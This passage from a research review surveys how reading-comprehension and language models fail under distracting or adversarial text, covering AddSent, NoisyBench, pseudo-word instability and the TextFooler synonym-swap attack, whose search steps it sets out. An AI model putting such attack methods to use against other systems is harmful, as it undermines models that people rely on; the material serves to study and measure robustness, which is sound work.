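|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
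| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested | not tested |

Most of the 13-point drop in human scores under AddSent comes from how the test counts mistakes. For each question, AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of the passage. Suppose people make a careless mistake on 5% of attempts, whatever the passage says. The chance of at least one mistake in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so their score would fall even if all five versions were identical. AddOneSent is the fairer measure because it gives one attempt per question, and people lost only 3.4 points under it.

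The models' AddSent score also comes from the worst of several attempts, so the fairest comparison uses AddOneSent, which lowers the models' score by about 29 points and people's by 3.4.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures under AddSent. The added sentence contradicted the right answer in only one, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They found no contradictions in 100 AddAny failures either, but they could not run AddAny against people because it has to query its target too many times.

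### Overstability and matching words

When a model failed under AddSent, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in 27.3% of their mistakes, which suggests that the added sentence did not cause most of them.

Adversarial images usually exploit oversensitivity, in which a classifier changes its answer although the picture still shows the same thing. Jia and Liang attribute the failures under AddSent to the opposite fault, overstability. They contrast "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which describe different events but which a model that relies on shared words may treat as alike. Under AddSent, the model's mistake is to treat a sentence about something else as if it addressed the question. This can look like oversensitivity because the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the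 same.

The pattern of failures supports this explanation. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right under AddSent, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. If the genuine sentence already matches the question closely, a distractor has little chance of matching it better. The ensemble also did better on short questions. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, and in a short question that may leave too little overlap to mislead the model. This evidence is indirect, because questions that repeat the passage's wording may simply be easier.

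Word matching cannot explain all of the drop in scores, because AddCommon lowered the average score by almost 30 points without deliberately using the question's words. AddAny's word strings depended heavily on the model they were built for. Strings built against the single Match-LSTM model reduced its score to 7.6 but the BiDAF ensemble's only to 60.9. AddSent's sentences worked much better across models, which suggests that they exploit a weakness the models share. A later section covers automated searches for word strings that work on many inputs.

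The training data may explain this common weakness. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, point out that most SQuAD answers are in sentences structured like the question. A model that looks for such a sentence will usually be right, so training rarely penalizes this strategy.

Results on a different dataset fit this explanation. In *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) used RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from school English exams, many of which require inference. They turned each question and its correct answer into a statement and added it to the end of the passage. A model that matched words in the question to words in the passage should have found the answer easily, but none of the five models gained more than about 1.6 percentage points.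 The five included adapted versions of BiDAF and other SQuAD systems, so word matching does not seem to come from the network design alone. But these models scored only 42% to 44% on ordinary RACE questions, where guessing gives 25%, so they may have been too weak to use any hint.

### Training on the attack

The obvious remedy is to train on passages that contain distractors. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on the original SQuAD data plus a copy with uncorrected AddSent sentences added. Its F1 score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on the original passages fell by less than a point.

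A slightly modified adversary, AddSentMod, puts the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses different fake answers. For example, the fake answer to a question about a person is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 under AddSentMod, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model trained without distractors. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, so the retraining had mostly added new shortcuts that happened to work against AddSent.

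Wang and Bansal used a stronger model based on BiDAF to separate the effects of position and fake answers. They compared ordinary training with retraining on AddSent sentences and retraining on varied distractors. The varied distractors appeared at random positions, and their fake answers came from the real answers to other questions. In both kinds of retraining, passages with distractors made up 20% of the training data. The table shows F1 scores.

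| Training data | No distractor | At the end (AddSent) | At the start | Random position | At the start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent sentences | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The distractor's position mattered most. Moving it to the start of the passage lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. The model trained on varied distractors did about equally well on all four adversarial tests.

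This gives some support to the idea that diverse training data helps, but the tests varied only the two features that Wang and Bansal had varied in training. Every distractor was still an altered question turned into a statement. The experiment shows that varied training data can remove a cue that someone has identified. To find out whether it also protects against an attack that nobody anticipated, researchers would need a test that differs from the training data in some other way.

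"Adversarial training" can also mean a different method, which makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent words inside the network. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) concludes that this method improves ordinary scores but does not defend against sentences like AddSent's. However, *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about 5% in F1 for RoBERTa under AddSent and AddOneSent.

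### The same test on pretrained models

Jia and Liang tested systems that predated BERT and other heavily pretrained models. Miller and colleagues ran AddSent and AddOneSent on more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, including BERT and its successor XLNet. Each additional F1 point on the ordinary test was associated with about 1.5 additional points under AddSent, so the gap between the two scores tended to narrow as models improved.

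Ordinary accuracy predicted AddSent scores less reliably than it predicted scores on new questions about other texts. It accounted for about 73% of the variation between models under AddSent, but for at least 89% on each of four new test sets. Models already differed in effective robustness in 2017. Two that Jia and Liang tested, jNet and the single-model Mnemonic Reader, scored almost the same on the original passages (78.6 and 78.5), but 37.9 and 46.6 under AddSent.

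Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA, a pretrained model from 2020, on AddSent. After fine-tuning on SQuAD alone, the version with 110 million parameters answered 85.5% of questions exactly right on ordinary passages and 68.9% on passages with distractors. The 14-million-parameter version fell from 78.2% to 54.0%. These are exact-match scores, so they are not directly comparable with the F1 scores above. Pretraining had clearly not removed the problem in models of this size.

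Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's main result, 89.9% under AddSent after further training, is much less certain. That training used AddSent examples, and they do not explain how they kept these separate from the test examples. Their error tables cover 3,560 items, but Jia and Liang started from only 1,000 questions, so the set presumably contains several versions of many questions. Even a random split would then put near-copies of test items in the training data. They also trained on 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the number in the SQuAD set they tested on. If these were the same questions, the model could have memorized the answers. They did not try a modified adversary such as AddSentMod, the natural check after the 2017 result.

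### Questions written to beat a model

AddSent's distractors are all built the same way, whereas for *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues asked people to find their own ways of making a model fail. Online workers read a passage, wrote a question and marked the answer, and the model then answered the question. If the model's answer had an F1 score above 40%, the worker had to try again. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

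Some of the failures were specific to a single training run. By design, each original model got none of the questions written against it exactly right. But when Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same models on the same data with a different random starting point, BiDAF got 11.6% exactly right, RoBERTa 16.1% and BERT 18.9%. Failures collected from one copy of a model therefore make that type of model look somewhat worse than it is.

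The next table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa trained on SQuAD alone and on SQuAD plus all three sets of adversarial questions. The human scores come from one person per question, and the researchers had dropped questions that none of three people could answer.

| Test questions | SQuAD only | With adversarial questions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 86.3 | 86.9 | not tested here |
| Written against BiDAF | 64.3 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
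| Written against BERT | 43.5 | 65.1 | 76.9 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 26.7 | 52.7 | 73.7 |

These drops partly reflect harder questions, not just brittleness as defined here. In samples of 100 questions per set, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions, but for 8% of those written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions more often required background knowledge or combining several facts. People also scored lower on them, though RoBERTa's score fell far more.

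Training on these questions carried over better than training on AddSent, but the clear gains were on other adversarial questions. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 SQuAD questions, it scored 22.1 on the questions written against it. With 10,000 questions written against the much weaker BiDAF, it scored 39.9, almost as high as the 41.0 it reached with questions written against RoBERTa itself. This may be because human questions are more varied, although the training and test questions also came from the same task and instructions. There was little sign of a benefit on ordinary questions that people had typed into Google. RoBERTa scored 66.9 on these after training on the BiDAF questions and 62.8 after training on SQuAD, a gain not much larger than the usual difference between training runs. Training on the RoBERTa questions gave 61.6.

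### Edits by Wikipedia editors

Both kinds of test rely on someone trying to make a model fail. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) instead used changes that Wikipedia's editors had made for their own reasons. They replaced each passage with an edited version from its revision history and kept the questions whose answers still appeared in the edited version.

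Most models lost less than 1.5% of their score on the full set of edited SQuAD passages, both among BERT and similar models and among the larger chat models. Falcon-7B, however, lost 5.4% on one version of SQuAD. Ordinary editing thus lowered scores far less than AddSent did.

Wu and colleagues also report larger drops for GPT-4o, of 7.8% and 6.2%, on two sets of questions chosen because older models failed them after an edit. For each pair of passages, they also chose which version to call the "original" based on which order produced more failures. GPT-4o was not used in the selection, so its drop suggests that it shares some weaknesses with the older models. But on the first set, the drop is a net loss of only 17 out of 234 questions. In a sample of similar failures by older models, people could still find the right answer in 86% of cases. If the other 14% is typical, about 33 of the 234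 questions may be faulty, enough to account for the whole drop.

One of the edits closely resembles an AddSent distractor, although the editor had not intended to mislead anyone. A passage on University of Chicago alumni mentioned Jon Corzine, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. The editor added more names, including Jon Winkelried, a former chief operating officer of the same bank. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had attended the university, GPT-3.5 answered Corzine with the original passage and Winkelried with the edited one.

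Performance fell more on harder datasets. Thirteen open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters lost an average of 22% on DROP, where questions often involve counting or comparing facts from the passage. But Wu and colleagues had people check only the SQuAD examples. On DROP, an edit that adds or removes a fact could change the correct answer, even if the old answer still appears in the text.

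### Current frontier models

No one appears to have published a run of the original AddSent test on the frontier models of 2026. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh list larger models as future work. *Power in Numbers* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write AddSent-style distractors, but tested a small version of ELECTRA. Some researchers have moved away from such tests. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), but used only datasets with naturally occurring differences because they considered these more representative of real conditions.

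*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) has the closest result for a large model. Adding four fake but related paragraphs to the input lowered GPT-4's F1 score from 91.1 to 77.0. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and four such paragraphs are a much stronger distraction than one sentence.

If a current model scored well on the unchanged 2017 test, the result could be due to contamination, because the test's questions and distractors have been public for nine years. A more informative test would need new passages and distractors, with fake answers and distractor positions that differ from AddSent's.

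## Distracting and irrelevant text given to recent models

Jia and Liang's test added one distracting sentence to a short passage. Models can now read hundreds of pages at once, and in ordinary use much of that text is irrelevant, so it can distract a model even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection and puts whatever it finds into the prompt along with the user's question. Old chat messages and the output of software tools also fill the context, all the text a model receives before it answers.

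### From added sentences to added paragraphs

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues built a dataset, GSM-IC, by adding an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic word problems. For example, a problem about one person's bank balance might gain a sentence about someone else's rent. Accuracy fell sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

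Shi and colleagues scored the models in two ways. Micro accuracy is the share of all altered problems that a model solves. Macro accuracy is the share of original problems for which it solves every altered version. A model that solves nine out of ten versions of every problem has a micro accuracy of 90% and a macro accuracy of 0%. (The section on rewritten problems covers irrelevant clauses in a later arithmetic test, GSM-Symbolic.)

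By 2024, distractors that merely shared words with the question no longer misled large models much. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. It reused a 2019 attack that added paragraphs worded like the question to mislead older, fine-tuned models. The attack barely changed the F1 score of Llama-2-70B, which was 54.6 with the added paragraphs and 53.9 without them.

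Fake paragraphs that formed a complete but wrong chain of reasoning misled models much more. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The fake paragraphs describe a 1983 combat game by a different company and name the creator of its 2003 remake. Paragraphs like these lowered GPT-3.5's F1 score from 77.2 to 52.7, and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. The fake paragraphs replaced other irrelevant paragraphs, so a longer input can't explain the drop. People had no difficulty finding the right answer.

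### NoisyBench

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models trained to reason before they answer. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, presents 2,766 questions under four conditions:

- no distractor;
- random documents, drawn from a question-answering collection;
- random chats, drawn from real conversations between users and chatbots;
- hard distractors, which look relevant to the question but do not help to answer it.

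The questions come from eleven datasets. SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique test whether a model can answer from retrieved documents. BBEH-Mini, AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond test reasoning in logic, competition mathematics and science. Self-Awareness, Survival-Instinct and BBQ (a test of social bias) test what the researchers call alignment. The last two are TauBench's retail and airline customer-service tasks, in which the model has to use software tools. The retrieval datasets already had hard distractors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard distractors for the reasoning and alignment questions.

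The table shows some of the scores.

| Model and dataset | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME25 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BBQ | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
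| DeepSeek-R1, BBQ | 93.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Survival-Instinct | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51 points on MultihopRAG with hard distractors, but gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than five on the same dataset. DeepSeek-R1 did worse there with random documents than with hard distractors. On AIME25, which has only 30 problems, hard distractors lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by less than the value of one problem. These results don't support a single figure for how much distractors harm a model.

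In Lee and colleagues' table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 33.7 on BBQ with hard distractors, although they attribute these large drops to random distractors alone. Random text lowered the two models' BBQ scores by at most ten points, but random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's Survival-Instinct score by about 31 points.

Most of the scores are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Where a benchmark had no standard k, the researchers used eight. This measure is lenient. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly falls from 90% to 50% per attempt, its chance of being right at least once in eight attempts is still 99.6%. A small drop in pass@8 can therefore hide a large loss of reliability.

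The average scores have the opposite problem and make the losses look larger. Lee and colleagues report that distractors lowered the models' averages by between 9% and about 80%, but they used the harmonic mean. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, this is

n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate a harmonic mean. The 80% drop is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard distractors. Its score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the reciprocal of 0.8 makes up 72% of the sum in the denominator. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean fell by 38% and the ordinary mean by 29%.

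These losses are still substantial, but faulty items may account for part of them, because the researchers relied on a language model to check that their generated distractors did not change the right answer.

### Training models to ignore distractors

Lee and colleagues then tried to make three of the smaller models more robust. One method was a prompt designed to help models find and use information in a large collection of documents. The others trained the models on NoisyInstruct, a dataset with random documents, random chats and hard distractors, through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. A further version of the reinforcement learning, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information in the input before it answered.

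The next table gives the harmonic means with hard distractors.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, even though the training examples contained distractors. The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting, in which further training damages a model's existing abilities. Reinforcement learning with RARE worked best for all three models, but it raised the largest model's score by only 2.8 points.

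Some of the reported gains are uncertain. With random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B after RARE training, a gain of 55%. But the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6, which makes the gain 25%. The baseline is also in doubt. On AIME25 with random documents, Qwen3-4B scored 18.7 before RARE training and 28.8 after it in this experiment, but the main results list a score of 60.0 before training. The paper describes the model as the same version in both cases, so some other setting must have differed.

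The training questions and documents differed from those in the benchmark, but the researchers generated the hard distractors for both with the same procedure. As with retraining on AddSent, the gains may therefore not carry over to new types of distractors.

### How many hard distractors it takes

Removing most of the misleading documents from a prompt may help less than expected. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, gave models a question and one passage containing the answer, then filled the rest of the context with distractors. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on a related topic that did not contain the answer. The others were random Wikipedia passages or repetitions of filler text beginning "The grass is green." The researchers kept the total length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors.

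Much of the damage came from the first 10%. To measure this, Gao and colleagues defined a drop ratio:

drop ratio = [accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%] / [accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%]

For Qwen2.5-7B, with filler text and a context of 128,000 tokens, 58% of the total loss occurred before the share of hard distractors passed a tenth. If every hard distractor did equal harm, the figure would be 10%. The pattern held for most of the models and datasets tested.

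They explain it through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Each earlier token has a score z, and its share of the attention is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. Suppose that a share p of the distractor text is hard, and that a hard token gets r times as much attention as an easy one. In a long context, the attention on the passage with the answer is then roughly proportional to

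1 / (1 + p(r − 1))

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference in score between hard and easy distractors was 5.83, which makes r, the ratio of their attention weights, about 340. When p, the share of distractors that are hard, rises from 0 to 0.1, attention on the answer passage falls to about 1/35 of its original level. Raising p to 1 reduces it to 1/340, so almost all of the possible loss occurs by the time 10% of the distractors are hard.

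This explains the shape of the curve better than its size, since accuracy fell less abruptly than attention does in the formula. Lee and colleagues found a related pattern in a Qwen3-4B model, which attended more to distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, though this correlation doesn't show that the attention caused the errors. Gao and colleagues sharpened the attention while the model was running, which should have favoured the right passage, but accuracy fell. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it.

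They also tested filtering, the usual remedy. One version started with 80% hard distractors and gradually removed them, and the other did the same with random documents. Accuracy improved about equally in both as the context shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, so the gain came mainly from the shorter input. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only near the end, when just 3% of the remaining distractors were hard.

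The models in these experiments were open-weight, and some were small. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) found in *MUDDLE* that newer commercial models did better. They asked 270 questions about long documents, adding two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each as distractors. Hard distractors were on the same topic as the source document, and people checked that they did not contain the answer. Random distractors were hard distractors taken from other questions, so the two groups were similar in length and origin. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

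| Model | Source document only | With four random documents | With four hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

The difference between hard and random documents was statistically significant for GPT-5-mini when Luo and colleagues combined the results for two and four documents. Neither type had much effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers ran each condition only once, and gaps of a few points are hard to measure with 270 questions. But the losses are far smaller than the worst in NoisyBench, so a hard distractor doesn't always cause a large loss in a recent model.

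### Meaningless text and unstable answers

A stable average can hide large changes on individual questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) showed this in *The Illusion of Robustness* using text that contains no information. They joined random letters into pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and removed any that resembled common English words. They then placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before each question. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. The models answered with reasoning turned off or at its lowest available setting.

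For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's average chance of a right answer with the pseudo-words minus its chance without them. With N questions, instability is

I = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Taking absolute values stops gains and losses from cancelling out. Worst-tail degradation measures only the harm. It is the average loss among the K% of questions where the model's chance of success fell most:

W_K = −(1/m) Σ Δᵢ, summed over the m questions with the lowest Δᵢ

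Here m is K% of N, rounded up, and Zhang and colleagues set K to 10. Suppose a model answers four questions with the following chances of success.

| Question | Without pseudo-words | With pseudo-words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| 2 | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

Average accuracy does not change, but instability is (60 + 50 + 0 + 10) / 4, or 30 percentage points. Worst-tail degradation over the worst 25%, which is one question, is 60 points. A user who needs the answer to question 1 does not benefit from the improvement on question 2.

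Random variation can produce similar figures, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers without pseudo-words and 20 with them, two for each of ten different texts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, its accuracy on the two sets will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if the pseudo-words have no effect. To correct for this, they repeatedly drew two groups from the answers given without pseudo-words, calculated the same measures, and subtracted the average result from the observed figures. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, they attributed 2.2 of the 4.6 points of observed instability to chance, leaving 2.4.

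The corrected results for GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large 3 are below, in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy without pseudo-words | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
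| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Mistral Large 3 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| SimpleQA, Mistral Large 3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

Mistral Large 3 lost only 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro overall, but 47 points on the tenth of the questions where it lost the most. GPT-5.5 was much more stable. The losses on Humanity's Last Exam were small partly because accuracy was already low and had little room to fall. A second check used half the answers to select the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the loss. It gave similar results for MMLU-Pro, with losses of 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 51.8 for Mistral Large 3.

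The affected questions differed from model to model. The average correlation between two models' changes on each MMLU-Pro question was 0.00. Noise alone cannot explain this, because two halves of the same model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73. If the pseudo-words triggered a shortcut that the models shared, one would expect the models to fail on some of the same questions. AddSent's sentences, in contrast, often worked on several models.

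Ambiguous wording also did not predict which answers would change. Answers tended to change more on questions where the model was already uncertain, but this uncertainty did not predict whether the pseudo-words would help or hurt. In one example, GPT-5.4 had to calculate 22 / 2 + 9. Without pseudo-words, it first wrote 19 and then corrected this to 20, but with them it kept the incorrect 19.

One possible cause of distraction is contextual entrainment, described in *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Models give a higher probability to tokens that have already appeared in the context, whether or not they are relevant. This can also help. When a sentence about the language of Russia was added before "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations shifted from words such as "love" and "football" to words such as "Spanish". But Zhang and colleagues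 argue that copying cannot fully explain their results, because pseudo-words have little in common with the questions or answers.

Irrelevant but more natural text also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable. On MMLU-Pro, a history of unrelated questions and answers caused more instability than pseudo-words did. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect.

Further training did not reliably make models more stable. In Olmo 3 7B, an open-weight model with published training checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning barely changed accuracy but substantially increased instability. Developers had also trained the model on three different data mixtures late in pretraining, starting from the same checkpoint each time. Instability was 5.2 points with mostly mathematics and code, 6.5 with mostly question-answering data, and 6.9 with a more even mixture of the two. The even mixture also gave the highest accuracy.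 The comparison covers only one model, but it gives no sign that mixing more kinds of data makes answers more stable.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Lee and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning often lowers accuracy when distractors are present. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning made answers more stable but did not remove the problem.

To support the first claim, Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity. As the distractors became more similar to the questions, models wrote longer chains of thought and made more mistakes. But reasoning effort was kept on high for every model that had that setting, so the result does not show that the same model would have done better on the same question with less reasoning. A confusing distractor could cause both the extra reasoning and the mistakes, even if the reasoning helped.

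Zhang and colleagues varied the reasoning effort. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, raising it from none to low sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. They also asked GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default, to think step by step. Its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8 to 7.6.

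The choice of models does not seem to explain the disagreement. Both NoisyBench and the second study tested gpt-oss-120b. In the second study, pseudo-words lowered its accuracy on MMLU-Pro by an average of 0.6 points at low effort and 0.4 points at high effort, while its accuracy without them rose from 77.4% at low effort to 82.2% at high effort. More effort thus did not increase the model's average loss, at least when the distractors were meaningless.

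The type of distractor could matter more. Pseudo-words give a model nothing to reason about, whereas a hard distractor can supply a plausible wrong step for it to build on. Neither study tested this by giving models the same hard distractors at several levels of reasoning effort. The clearest difference between the studies is that Lee and colleagues observed how long models reasoned, while Zhang and colleagues controlled how much they could reason. The second design is better suited to showing cause and effect, so there is currently little reason to reduce reasoning to protect against distractors.

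## Adversarial inputs found by automated search

A person writing a challenge set has to suspect a weakness first, but a search algorithm can find failures that nobody thought to look for. It needs only a way to alter the input and a measure of how badly the model then performs. Jia and Liang's AddAny uses such a search to build a new string of words for each question. Other researchers have applied the idea to film reviews, news stories and pairs of sentences.

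### The search as an optimization problem

The measure is usually the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Let f be the model, x the input, y the right answer and S(x) the set of edited versions of x that keep its meaning. The search looks for the version with the highest loss:

x_adv = argmax L(f(x′), y), over all x′ in S(x)

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) give the same formula for images, where S(x) contains every image within a small distance of the original. The search is fairly easy for images because the gradient shows whether making a pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the loss, and the algorithm shifts every pixel a tiny amount in that direction.

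Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, because a model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small change to those numbers usually gives a list that matches no word. There are also too many combinations of whole words to try them all. With 50 possible synonyms for each word, a 20-word sentence has 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴. Deciding which edits belong in S(x) is also hard, since one new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

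Xu and colleagues distinguish between a model's risk, its average loss on ordinary inputs, and its adversarial risk, its average loss on the worst allowed version of each input. Adversarial risk can be much higher. Suppose a review has 1,000 acceptable rewordings and the model misreads one. A thorough search would find that one, and the review would count as a failure, even though a rewording picked at random would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a mistake. A successful search therefore proves that failures exist, but not that users will encounter them often. A search that finds no failures may have missed some.

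### Swapping in synonyms

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which avoids trying every combination of word changes by starting with the most important words. The method needs access to the model's answers and confidence scores, but not its parameters.

1. The program deletes each word in turn and records how much the model's confidence in the right label falls. This gives a ranking of the words by importance.
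2. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech. It drops any that change the sentence too much according to a separate program that scores similarity of meaning.
3. If a synonym makes the model's answer wrong, the search ends. Otherwise the program keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and goes on to the next word.

In one film review, it replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which was enough to reverse a classifier's verdict.

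The table shows the accuracy of BERT, fine-tuned separately for each task. For the third column, the program changed the same share of words but at random positions.

| Task | Original text | Random words changed | Important words changed | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0 | 68.3 | 11.5 | 16.7% |
| News topics | 94.2 | 80.8 | 12.5 | 22.0% |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 59.2 | 4.0 | 18.5% |

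On the longer IMDb reviews, changing 6.1% of the words lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. If the edits preserve the meaning, this is severe oversensitivity. But the third column shows how much of the drop depends on targeting the right words. Even that column overstates the effect of ordinary rewording, because the program still chose replacements to mislead the model.

### Whether the edits keep the meaning

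Jin and colleagues had people label 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered SNLI pairs. The labels matched those for the original text for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. Some of the mismatches arise because the alteration changes the correct label. For example, if the premise is about a kid running and the program changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label changes from "entailment" to "neutral", and a model that answers "neutral" is right.

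Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made a larger check in *Adversarial GLUE*. They built a benchmark, AdvGLUE, from five tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They ran TextFooler and other automated attacks against three models based on BERT and RoBERTa. An automatic filter dropped examples that did not fool all three models, and examples in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five online workers then labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

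About 90% of the generated examples were rejected. In their summary, Wang and colleagues attribute all of these rejections to edits that changed the meaning or misled people, but their detailed figures do not support that. An automatic filter first removed 60–80% of the examples. Of the examples that workers then reviewed, 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed, and another 20–30% failed because most workers chose a different label, which means they judged that the right answer had changed. About half or more of the reviewed examples were therefore unusable.

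These shares may not hold for automated edits in general. If an edit changes the right answer, every good model should change its answer too, and the filter will wrongly count the edit as having fooled all three. Requiring an edit to work on several models may therefore have raised the share of faulty edits. But the limit on changed words probably removed many of the worst distortions. Either way, an attack's success rate is unreliable until people have checked the examples.

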